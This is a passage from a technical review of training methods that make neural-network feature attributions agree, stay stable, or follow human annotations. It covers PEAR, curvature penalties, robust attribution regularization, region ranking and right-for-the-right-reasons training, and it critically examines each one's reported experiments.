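Suppose two features have scores with magnitudes 0.4 and 0.5, so their ordinary ranks are 1 and 2. With a smoothing strength of 0.2, their soft ranks are 1.25 and 1.75. If the gap between the scores shrinks to 0.05, the soft ranks move to 1.375 and 1.625. Because the soft ranks change with the scores, they provide a gradient for training. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones, and small changes in the scores no longer affect them.

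The second derivatives that the penalty requires cost more for IntGrad than for Grad, because in practice IntGrad is an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$b \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x f\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

PEAR's networks process 64 examples per update. At 50 points per path, each update would differentiate 3,200 gradients for IntGrad and 64 for Grad. This is manageable because the networks have only about 21,000 parameters. The paper reports neither the number of points nor the training times, so it provides no measurements for estimating how much computation larger models would need.

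### Which version of Integrated Gradients?

The formula above follows Schwarzschild and colleagues, who describe IntGrad only as the average gradient along a path. The standard formula also multiplies that average by the input's distance from the baseline, as recent work such as *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) still does.

The results also suggest that IntGrad was computed without multiplying by the input. In a test with random features added to the Bank Marketing data, IntGrad never ranked a random feature among the five most important for the ordinary network, while Grad did so for 1.1% of inputs and Gradient times Input for 43.2%. Multiplying by the input can give a random feature a large score when its value happens to be large, even if the network barely responds to it. If IntGrad had included the multiplication,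 its results should have been closer to those of Gradient times Input.

Without the multiplication, the units term from the previous section disappears, and the penalty acts only on how the gradient changes between the baseline and the input.

Other comparisons in the paper, such as Grad with Gradient times Input, do compare scores in different units. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the COMPAS comparison and argued that explainers disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explanations are better than others.

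### Which functions satisfy the penalty

Schwarzschild and colleagues also chose Grad and IntGrad because they expected the pair to make the model's logits more linear. Logits are the raw class scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. One easy way to make the gradient at an input match the average gradient along IntGrad's path is to keep the gradient constant.

But functions that are not linear can also satisfy the penalty. Consider $f(x) = h(w\cdot x)$, which passes one weighted sum of the features through a steadily rising curve $h$. Its gradient is

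$$\nabla f(x) = h'(w\cdot x)\,w$$

so every gradient is a positive multiple of $w$. Grad and the averaged gradient correlate perfectly, however curved $h$ is.

A function can even switch between features without being penalized. Take $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the whole path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is (1, 0) for the input (2, 1) and (0, 1) for the input (1, 2). Grad therefore equals the averaged gradient at both inputs, although the model relies on a different feature at each. So the penalty acts on changes in the gradient's direction between the baseline and the input, and linearity is one of several ways to avoid such changes.

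### The experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues used three tabular datasets, each with two classes of about equal size. Bank Marketing has six features, with 7,933 training examples and 2,645 test examples. California Housing and Electricity each have seven features. California Housing has 15,475 training examples and 5,159 test examples, and Electricity has 28,855 and 9,619. The models were plain feed-forward networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, and the team reported results averaged over several training runs.

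Training ran for 30 passes over the data when $\lambda$ was 0 or 0.25, and for 50 passes when it was higher. The networks in the main comparison, between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, therefore also differ in training length. The paper includes no unpenalised network trained for 50 passes, which would separate the effect of the penalty from that of longer training. Longer training alone seems unlikely to explain the large gains in agreement, but it could affect the smaller differences.

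On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between Grad and IntGrad rose from 87% to 96% on test data. With seven features there are 21 pairs, so the number ranked in the same order rose from about 18 to about 20. The loss contains both explainers, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked and carried over to new inputs.

More interestingly, pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which appears in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings would give 50%. LIME uses no gradients, so the training is unlikely to have merely exploited a quirk in how software computes them. Schwarzschild and colleagues report gains on all six agreement metrics and for every pair of explainers they evaluated, although they call the results modest in some settings.

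It is less clear why these held-out explainers came to agree. In Han and colleagues' analysis, SmoothGrad recovers the weights of a linear model, and LIME recovers the weights times the inputs. If LIME behaves the same way in these experiments, making the network more linear would not be enough to make the two rankings match. The network's weights may also have become more unequal. When one feature has ten times the weight of another, multiplying by the inputs reverses their order only if the second feature's value is more than ten times as large. The paper doesn't report the spread of attribution scores before and after training, so we can't tell how much this contributed.

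The original 56% also may not have been a fault in the network. Sarpong and Commey write that it would be strange if plain gradients and KernelSHAP agreed, because they compute different quantities. SmoothGrad and LIME also compute different quantities from each other.

### The cost in accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still outperforms logistic regression. If a network trained for agreement does worse, a developer should use logistic regression instead, since it is a linear model and needs no explainer. The table gives test accuracy in percent for $\mu = 0.75$, and its last column shows how much of the network's lead over logistic regression disappeared at $\lambda = 0.5$.

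| Dataset | Logistic regression | Network, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Lead lost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 1% |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 51% |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 15% |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers accuracy only slightly, by 1.2 percentage points on Electricity and 1.7 on California Housing. But California Housing is a nearly linear problem, and the penalty removed half of the network's lead over logistic regression. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the remaining lead was 0.9 points. The rise in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME from 56% to 79% was on this same dataset.

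In one setting, with Pearson correlation alone and $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy on California Housing averaged 80.3%, below the 81.5% for logistic regression. So the paper's statement that its penalised networks all beat the linear baseline is true of the mixed penalty but not of every version it tested.

The paper also plots accuracy against pairwise rank agreement between LIME and SHAP for a range of $\lambda$. On all three datasets, raising $\lambda$ increased agreement and lowered accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim that a developer can choose a point along these curves, but not that the curves are the best possible trade-off. A vertical line marks logistic regression's accuracy, which is lower than the networks', but the plots do not show its agreement, so readers cannot tell whether the networks match it on that measure.

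Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared their networks with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They acknowledge that XGBoost performs well and has strong agreement on many tabular datasets without any penalty. Their networks achieved more agreement in some cases, but the researchers consider the comparison tangential because they wanted to develop a loss for neural networks. It would probably matter more to a bank or hospital that can choose its model. The penalty is easier to justify for problems that require a neural network, but the paper tested no such problems.

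### Does the penalty just make models linear?

To test their expectation about linearity, Schwarzschild and colleagues took three random test points and computed each network's logits across the plane through them. A linear model has straight, evenly spaced contour lines. As $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.75 and 0.95, the networks' contours often became straighter.

They also fitted a linear regression to the logits on each of ten random planes and measured its average absolute error. On the Electricity dataset, the error fell as $\lambda$ increased, so the penalty seemed to make networks more linear.

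Schwarzschild and colleagues then tried to get the same linearity with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights during training. It reduced the fitting error by a similar amount but barely improved agreement. They concluded that linearity alone is not enough to make explainers agree.

Another possible explanation for the measurement is that weight decay made the logits smaller without making the function more linear. If weight decay only halved every logit, the fitting error would also halve, since it is in the same units, and the network would look twice as linear. Every gradient would halve too but keep its direction, so the correlations between explainers would not change. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would have distinguished the two effects.

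For an exactly linear model, Grad and an IntGrad that leaves out the multiplication would agree perfectly, since both would return the model's weights. The conclusion that linearity is not enough can therefore apply only to partly linear models or to other pairs of explainers. The experiment does show that a developer can't get PEAR's gains just by increasing weight decay. The strongest weight decay setting also reduced accuracy on Electricity to 76.9%, below PEAR's 79.0% at $\lambda = 0.75$.

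The contour plots are better evidence about what PEAR does, because shrinking the logits cannot straighten a contour. But nonlinear functions can also have straight contours. Any function of the form $h(w\cdot x)$ has them, unevenly spaced if $h$ is curved, and satisfies the penalty perfectly.

### The junk-feature test

Agreement could also rise because explanations stop carrying information. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by adding enough random "junk" features to double the number of features in each dataset, then training new networks. They measured how often an explainer ranked at least one junk feature among its top five. More than 98% of random rankings would include one, because avoiding junk would require all five places to go to real features.

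For LIME on Electricity, the rate was 11.8% for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained with $\lambda = 0.5$. The rate improved most for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, falling from 43.1% to 0.1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the penalty had not corrupted the explanations.

Across six explainers and three datasets, the rate fell in 12 cases, stayed at zero in one and rose in five. All five increases were on California Housing. Four were small, at most 1.4 percentage points, but SHAP's rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The table gives no error estimates, so this increase may be due to chance. Still, California Housing is also where the penalty halved the network's lead over logistic regression, and SHAP is one of the two explainers in the trade-off plots. "No systematic increase" is a fair summary of the whole table, but it omits the SHAP increase, which deserved a follow-up.

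The test shows that explainers could usually still tell a useful feature from noise, but it could not detect every way explanations might become less informative. A network would pass if it led every explainer to give the same ranking for every input, as long as real features came first, but those explanations would contain nothing specific to one applicant or patient. The test also does not directly address shortcut features, which, unlike junk features, predict the training labels.

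### What the experiments left out

None of the datasets contained a known shortcut, and the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. The experiments therefore could not show whether the penalty reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts or helps when conditions change, and Schwarzschild and colleagues did not set out to show either. They also did not measure reliance on the real features independently of the explainers, for example by scrambling one feature at a time and recording how much accuracy fell.

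The loss accepts any two differentiable explainers, but the paper's experiments used only Grad and IntGrad for training. The paper leaves other pairs to future work, along with the question of how the choice of pair affects agreement between held-out explainers. It also suggests replacing IntGrad's straight path with one that passes through more realistic inputs. All the networks were small and all the data was tabular, so there are no results for images or text, where a single input can have thousands of features.

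The study also had no human participants. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that it is not yet known whether practitioners would make better judgements about models trained with PEAR. More agreement could spare practitioners an arbitrary choice between explainers, but it could also make them too confident in explanations that agree for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Later work

As of October 2026, PEAR appears to have no published replication, and no later method appears to penalise disagreement between two explainers during training. The evidence for this kind of penalty therefore comes from a single paper and its three datasets. A lack of code probably doesn't explain the missing replications, because Schwarzschild and colleagues published notebooks for reproducing their results.

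Most later work on the disagreement problem does not change the model. In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) combine attributions using a function that accounts for model accuracy and class probabilities. They report that it gave more consistent explanations than other consensus functions on four synthetic datasets. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores reducing disagreement in text summarisation by explaining a text in segments. It also describes AGREE, a 2023 framework that aggregates attributions according to how well they align. For images, *ConsensusXAI* (2026) clusters heatmaps of the concepts a network has learned and produces a single map of where they agree.

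These methods can give a user one explanation instead of several, but they do not change the model's parameters, so they cannot affect which features it relies on. An average of several explanations of the pneumonia model would still describe a model that treats asthma as protective.

Other researchers do use attributions in training but compare different things. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trains language models to make their explanations consistent with their answers. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) compares the explanation of an image with the explanation of an adversarial copy that preserves its meaning. If the network classifies the two differently, their consistency score is zero. Training then minimises

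$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,L_i(x_i,y_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for image $i$, and the weight $v_i$ is larger when the consistency score is lower. Attributions decide which images get more attention, but the loss contains no term that directly rewards consistent attributions. In the terms used earlier, this method targets stability.

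## Which other training methods make attributions agree or stay stable?

Some training methods can make explainers agree about a model even when the training loss contains no attributions. Others keep one explainer's scores steady when the input changes. Most tests of these methods measured attribution stability and accuracy on ordinary test data. Few measured accuracy under changed conditions, the only measure that bears on whether a model relies on robust features.

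### Agreement as a side effect

A recurrent text classifier turns each word $t$ into a list of numbers, the embedding $e_t$, and then computes a hidden state $h_t$ that combines the word with its context. The hidden states within one sentence are often very similar, so each describes the whole sentence more than its own word. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, suspected that this makes it harder for explainers to trace a prediction back to particular words. They tried two existing penalties designed to make hidden states more distinct.

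Conicity is the average cosine similarity between each of the $T$ hidden states and their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

It equals 1 if all the hidden states point the same way, and about 0.71 for two equally long states at right angles. Tying instead keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word:

$$\text{tying} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

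The researchers trained a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small Transformer, on four tasks with two classes each. In SUBJ, the model separates subjective from objective sentences about films. In SST and IMDB, it classifies whether a review is positive, and in TREC, whether a question is about a person or another kind of entity. The four explainers were IntGrad, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network) and a SHAP variant of each. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation over all six pairs of explainers.

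| Dataset | Recurrent, no penalty | Conicity | Tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .66 | .70 | .88 | .31 | .48 | .57 |
| SST | .65 | .90 | .86 | .28 | .27 | .60 |
| TREC | .52 | .98 | .93 | .35 | .34 | .53 |
| IMDB | .72 | .64 | .80 | .36 | .42 | .51 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, and conicity raised it in five. The largest gain was on TREC, where the explainers split into two families on the unpenalised recurrent network. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant correlated perfectly, and IntGrad and its variant correlated at .85, but pairs with one explainer from each family correlated at only .31 to .33. With conicity, the mean correlation was .98, so the two families nearly agreed.

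On IMDB, conicity lowered the recurrent network's Pearson correlation from .72 to .64 but raised its Kendall correlation, which compares only the order of the words, from .47 to .52. On SUBJ, it raised the Pearson correlation and lowered the Kendall correlation. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson correlation because tiny differences among unimportant words can distort a rank correlation. But the largest scores dominate Pearson correlation, so it can also rise only because the scores become concentrated on one word. Such concentration can't fully explain the rise on TREC, where conicity also raised the Kendall correlation from .37 to .77.

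The researchers chose the strongest penalty that kept F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, within 3 points of the unpenalised network on validation data. This partly explains why no network lost more than 3 points of F1 on test data. The results therefore show how much agreement the penalties produced within that limit, not that agreement can be increased without losing accuracy.

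Tying probably works by weakening interactions between words, which are one reason explainers disagree, as GRANITE's example showed. If every hidden state equalled its word's embedding, "not" could not change the hidden state of "good", and words could affect each other only in the layers that combine the states. Tying might therefore reduce accuracy more on a task that depends heavily on context than it did on these four.

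### Easy examples and low agreement

Jukić and colleagues also sorted examples by how often the network classified them correctly during training. It got easy examples right after all five passes over the data, ambiguous ones after two or three, and hard ones after none. They expected the most agreement on easy examples but found more on ambiguous ones in all four datasets. On SUBJ, the mean correlation without a penalty was .28 for easy examples, .48 for ambiguous ones and .40 for hard ones. Tying raised all three correlations, but the one for easy examples was still the lowest, at .52.

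On three of the four datasets, explainers agreed more about examples the network always got wrong than about those it always got right. High agreement on an input therefore does not show that the prediction is correct.

The researchers suggest that an easy example has many adequate explanations because it contains several pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own. They also found that when the network was confident, small changes in the embeddings had less effect on its internal representation of the sentence. So explainers can disagree about an input even when the function is flat around it. When the gradient is close to zero, small differences between methods can change how the features are ranked.

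Jukić and colleagues treat agreement as partial evidence of faithfulness, because one trained model should have one true ranking of features. The linear model discussed earlier is a counterexample, since Grad and IntGrad ranked its two features in opposite orders and both were correct. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot verify their assumption that most explainers are close to the truth. They measured agreement and F1 on test data from the same sources as the training data, so their results do not show whether either penalty favours robust features.

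### Why a bound on curvature limits how far a gradient can move

Two explainers that agree about an image can both give different scores after a slight change to it. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that barely visible changes to an image can give its explanation almost any chosen form while leaving the network's output almost the same. In one case, the heatmap displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

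Such attacks depend on curvature. For a function of one feature, the gradient is the slope, and the second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes. If the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, moving the input by 0.1 changes the slope by at most 0.2. With many features, the second derivatives form a matrix $H$, called the Hessian. Adding up the changes along the line from $x$ to $x'$ gives

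$$\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)\,(x'-x)\,d\alpha$$

If the size of $H$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds $H^*$, then

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le H^*\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

This is the definition of stability from the first section, with $H^*$ as the fixed multiple. For $f=x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$ and the size of $H$ is $\sqrt2$. Moving the input a distance of 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.1, which is within the limit of about 0.14.

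The bound limits the absolute change in the gradient, not changes in the ranking of the features. A model can meet a tighter bound just by scaling down its output, which leaves the ranking as fragile as before. Where the gradient is small, even a small change can reverse the order of the features.

### Weight decay, smooth activations and curvature penalties

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived this bound and used it to choose three ways of training image classifiers. One is weight decay, because smaller weights in each layer lower the largest possible Hessian. Another is to replace ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with a rounded version called Softplus:

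$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes it curve more gently. The remaining method adds $\zeta\lVert H\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\zeta$ sets the penalty's strength.

Computing the whole Hessian takes too much computation. An image from CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs used in the experiments, has 3,072 input values, so its Hessian has over nine million entries. But if $v$ has independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert H\rVert^2$. Training can therefore estimate the penalty from one random $v$ by computing $Hv$ as the gradient of $v\cdot\nabla f(x)$, which takes two backward passes instead of one per input value.

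To test stability, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. They rescaled each map to the same total, so smaller gradients alone could not raise the correlation. The table shows results for networks with Softplus ($\beta=10$) and no weight decay.

| Curvature penalty $\zeta$ | Test accuracy (%) | Correlation of gradient maps |
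|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6 | .34 |
| 0.000001 | 85.7 | .73 |
| 0.0001 | 84.1 | .90 |
| 0.01 | 80.1 | .94 |

A mild penalty more than doubled stability without lowering accuracy, but the strongest lowered it by 5.5 percentage points. For ReLU networks, moderate weight decay raised the correlation from .32 to .45 and accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. (In the PEAR experiments, weight decay barely improved agreement between explainers.) The three methods together also made other explainers more stable; IntGrad's correlation rose from .53 to .82.

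The theory limits the worst possible change in the explanation, but the experiments tested only random noise, not changes to the input designed to alter the explanation. They measured only stability and ordinary accuracy. The 2022 paper *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* later used all three methods as baselines for R2ET, which aims to preserve the ranking of features. This target addresses the problem that even a small change in the gradient can alter the ranking.

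### Training against the worst attribution change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained directly against deliberate attacks. For each training image $x$, their method searches a small neighbourhood $N(x)$ for the altered image $x'$ that changes the IntGrad attributions most. It then minimises

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x)}\big\lVert\text{IntGrad}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\rVert_1$$

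where the last term is the sum of the absolute scores. IntGrad here runs from the original image to the altered one, not from a black baseline, and it divides up the change in the loss $\ell$, not in a class score. If the path from a common baseline to $x'$ passed through $x$, these scores would be exactly the difference between the attributions of the two images.

IntGrad's scores add up to the change in the loss, which connects the method to adversarial training, where a model trains on the worst nearby copy of each image. If the penalty used the plain sum of the scores and $\lambda=1$, the objective would become

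$$\ell(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x',y)$$

which is the adversarial training objective. But positive and negative scores can cancel in a plain sum. If one pixel's score is 5 and another's is −5, the sum is 0, although the sum of absolute scores is 10. Chen and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide for a one-layer model. There, the worst alteration moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so nothing cancels. They also show that a one-step approximation of IntGrad turns their objective into the penalty on input gradients that Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992.

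The researchers attacked the trained networks by altering images to change the attributions but not the prediction. They then counted how many of the 100 most important pixels (1,000 for photographs of flowers) stayed in the top set. The table gives test accuracy followed by this overlap, both in percent, for the version of the training method that also penalises the loss on the altered image.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution penalty |
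|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 / 46.6 | 98.4 / 62.6 | 98.3 / 72.5 |
| Clothing | 90.9 / 39.0 | 85.7 / 46.1 | 85.4 / 72.1 |
| Traffic signs | 98.6 / 54.2 | 97.6 / 68.9 | 95.7 / 74.0 |
| Flowers | 86.8 / 8.1 | 83.8 / 55.9 | 82.4 / 66.3 |

On the flower dataset, adversarial training alone gave about four fifths of the improvement in overlap, although its objective doesn't penalise attribution changes that cancel out. On the clothing dataset it gave only about a fifth, so the attribution penalty added much more there. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as very small, but on the clothing dataset accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points, and adversarial training alone reduced it by nearly as much.

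The penalty was also hard to minimise. When training stopped on the digits dataset, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. The researchers blame the second derivatives, which became unstable as networks grew deeper. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proposes a related penalty, one minus the cosine similarity between the IntGrad maps of the original and altered images. This penalty ignores changes in the overall size of the scores. *FAR* (2020) gives a general objective that includes adversarial training and the penalties of Chen and colleagues as special cases.

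Besides stability and ordinary accuracy, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on images that an attacker had altered slightly. On flower images, it rose from 0% to 47%. This tests robustness to small perturbations, but not to a change such as a new hospital. They thought their method could plausibly help remove spurious correlations, because a model should not be able to attribute its output to them reliably, but they left this for future research. That reasoning is doubtful when a shortcut is present in every copy of an image, because a feature such as a metal token on an X-ray can receive the same high attribution score before and after a tiny alteration.

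### Stability from a larger learning rate

Curvature penalties and searches for the worst alteration both add computation to every training step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports similar stability from raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

A one-parameter example shows how a larger learning rate can reduce curvature. If the loss is $\tfrac12a\theta^2$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta a)\theta$. This approaches the minimum only if $a<2/\eta$, so with a larger $\eta$, training can settle only where the loss curves more gently as the parameters change. But the stability of attributions depends on curvature with respect to the *input*. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a larger learning rate also lowers input curvature on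 average, provided that training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth and a certain ratio between the sizes of activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They tested this on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. Their sensitivity score measures roughly how far a small alteration can turn an attribution's direction without changing the output much. It runs from about 0 to 2, and lower scores mean more stable attributions. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

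| Training | Validation accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | .61 |
| Larger learning rate | 83 | .10 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84 | .11 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | .21 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75 | .10 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10 | .00 |

The model in the last row has perfectly stable attributions but an accuracy of 10%, which is chance for ten classes, so a stability score means little without an accuracy score.

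The larger learning rate nearly matched the gradient penalty on accuracy, and the penalty took about four times as long to train. However, the first two rows seem to differ only in learning rate, so the 6 percentage point gap between them suggests that the ordinary network's learning rate was far from the best. Some of the gain may come from that poor setting. More generally, the result means that comparing two attribution methods can be misleading if their learning rates differ.

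The improvement often did not extend to attention weights, which people also use to explain Transformers. These weights are positive and add up to 1. With two weights, a shift from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a distance of 1.41, but if training keeps both between 0.4 and 0.6, they can move at most 0.28. Higher learning rates allow more concentrated weights, which an attack can move further. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the requirement that the weights add up to 1, a higher learning rate could make them more stable too. They measured stability, accuracy and training compute for networks trained from scratch on small datasets, and did not test the networks under changed conditions.

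### Consistency under flips and crops

Some training methods for image classifiers penalise explanations that don't change as they should when the image is altered. Flipping an image should flip its heatmap, for example, but adding noise should leave the heatmap where it is. These methods usually use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of one layer of the network. *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021) penalises the squared difference between the heatmaps of an image and an altered copy. This penalty doesn't require labels, so the method can also train on unlabelled images.

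*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021) trains a network with a loss called CGC (Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency). The loss pulls the heatmap of a scaled, cropped and perhaps flipped image towards the original image's heatmap after the same transformation, and pushes it away from the heatmaps of other images. Without the comparison to other images, a network could satisfy the loss by producing the same uniform heatmap for every image.

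Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that consistent heatmaps need not mean consistent evidence if Grad-CAM is unfaithful. They replace the heatmap with a search that measures the network's output directly. The search divides an image into 16 regions and starts from a blank image. At each step, it reveals the region that most raises a score. The score is higher when the visible regions alone support the predicted class and when the rest of the image does not. The search stops once the output for that class reaches 0.7.

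Training then transforms the image and requires the corresponding regions to win again in the same order. If $q(r)$ is the score after revealing region $r$, and $r^*$ is the region that should win, the loss for each competing region is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(q(r)-q(r^*)+\delta\big)$$

This term is zero only if $r^*$ wins by at least the margin $\delta$. A second term requires the final set of regions to reach 0.7 again. The method uses only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

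Because $q$ consists of model outputs, training needs no second derivatives. One pass over ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, took 5.4 hours on one processor, the same as with CGC, but used 39 GB of memory instead of CGC's 64 GB. The loss also changes the network's outputs when parts of an image are missing, so changing only the network's gradients can't satisfy it.

### What happened to accuracy under shift

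Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Transformer on ImageNet with several methods and tested it on datasets that differ from the training photographs. ObjectNet shows objects in varied poses and surroundings, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Region ranking" is their method, and R2ET is the earlier method for keeping feature rankings stable.

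| Test set | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | CGC | R2ET | Region ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| ObjectNet | 36.1 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| Sketches | 35.4 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 27.4 | 36.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.7 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 21.1 |

These are the only results in this section that bear on robust features. Region ranking did best on every shifted dataset. R2ET, which is also meant to stabilise attributions, did worse than the untouched pretrained network on all four shifted datasets in the table. It lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet too, so it may have damaged the network in general, and its developers might have tuned it better. Even so, training for stable attributions does not guarantee better accuracy under shift.

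Region ranking's advantage may also come from its learning rate, which was apparently a quarter of the one used for ordinary fine-tuning and CGC. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 6 percentage points on sketches, and smaller steps might have preserved more of what the pretrained network could do. The comparison between CGC and ordinary fine-tuning is cleaner because they seem to have used the same learning rate. CGC scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on ObjectNet and 6.5 points higher on sketches.

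But CGC's gains did not come with more stable explanations on the measure Jiao and colleagues used. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they compared the regions their search selected before and after flipping an image. The overlap score was .14 for the ordinary network, .13 for CGC and .27 for region ranking. Because region ranking uses the same search in training, its higher score shows that the training met its target, but not that the network's explanations would be more stable with other explainers.

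The result was weaker with a held-out explainer. The search placed the selected region on the labelled object in 82% of images before training and 89% after. The corresponding score for Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explainer for Transformers, stayed near 87%, but on a larger Transformer it rose from 49% to 56%.

Jiao and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks on the geometric changes that the method is meant to handle. Averaged over cropping, rotation, warping and scaling, accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points for one network and 0.33 for the other, but the second became slightly less accurate on cropped and rotated images. Gains this small could depend on the training run, and the paper gives no error estimates. The preprint is also unfinished. It contains a note that one metric's name still needs checking, and it gives two different figures, 24% and 37%, for how much of the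 image a network relies on, though both apparently describe the same network.

Even if the gains hold up, they may not come from consistent explanations. Region ranking trains the network on transformed images with most regions hidden, and training on incomplete images could itself improve accuracy when conditions change. An ablation only partly separates these two possibilities. When the ranking term was removed but the final regions still had to support the class, accuracy was 45.5% instead of 53.1% on noisy images and almost the same on blurred ones. Training a network on the same partly hidden images, without any target derived from attributions, would show how much the attributions contribute.

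## How are models trained to be right for the right reasons?

Training for stable or matching attributions gives a model no information about which features to ignore. In right for the right reasons (RRR), a method Ross and colleagues published in 2017, a person marks irrelevant features in the training data, and the loss penalises the model's input gradients on them. Later methods changed the explainer, the kind of human input or how training uses that input.

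### Three terms in the loss

For $N$ training examples with $D$ features and $K$ classes, the RRR loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,G_{nd}\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad G_{nd}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, where $p_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, $G_{nd}$ is the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Unannotated examples therefore add nothing to this term. The third term is weight decay.

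The penalty uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. If the network turns a score $z$ into a probability $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $z$. At $p=0.99$, these factors are about 0.01 and −0.98. A penalty on the gradient of $p$ would therefore nearly vanish once the network became confident, whatever features it relied on. The factor for the summed log probabilities is zero at $p=0.5$, so with two classes the penalty acts mainly on confident predictions.

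In logistic regression, marking asthma for every pneumonia patient would penalise the square of $(1-2p)\,w_{\text{asthma}}$. Training would shrink the asthma weight towards zero, much as an analyst could do by hand. A neural network has no single asthma weight to edit, so RRR penalises the gradient instead.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but saw two problems. A relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, where a slight change does not affect the class. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. For an irrelevant feature, the target is zero. However, penalizing gradients on irrelevant features does not specify what the model should use instead, so it may learn another shortcut that nobody has marked.

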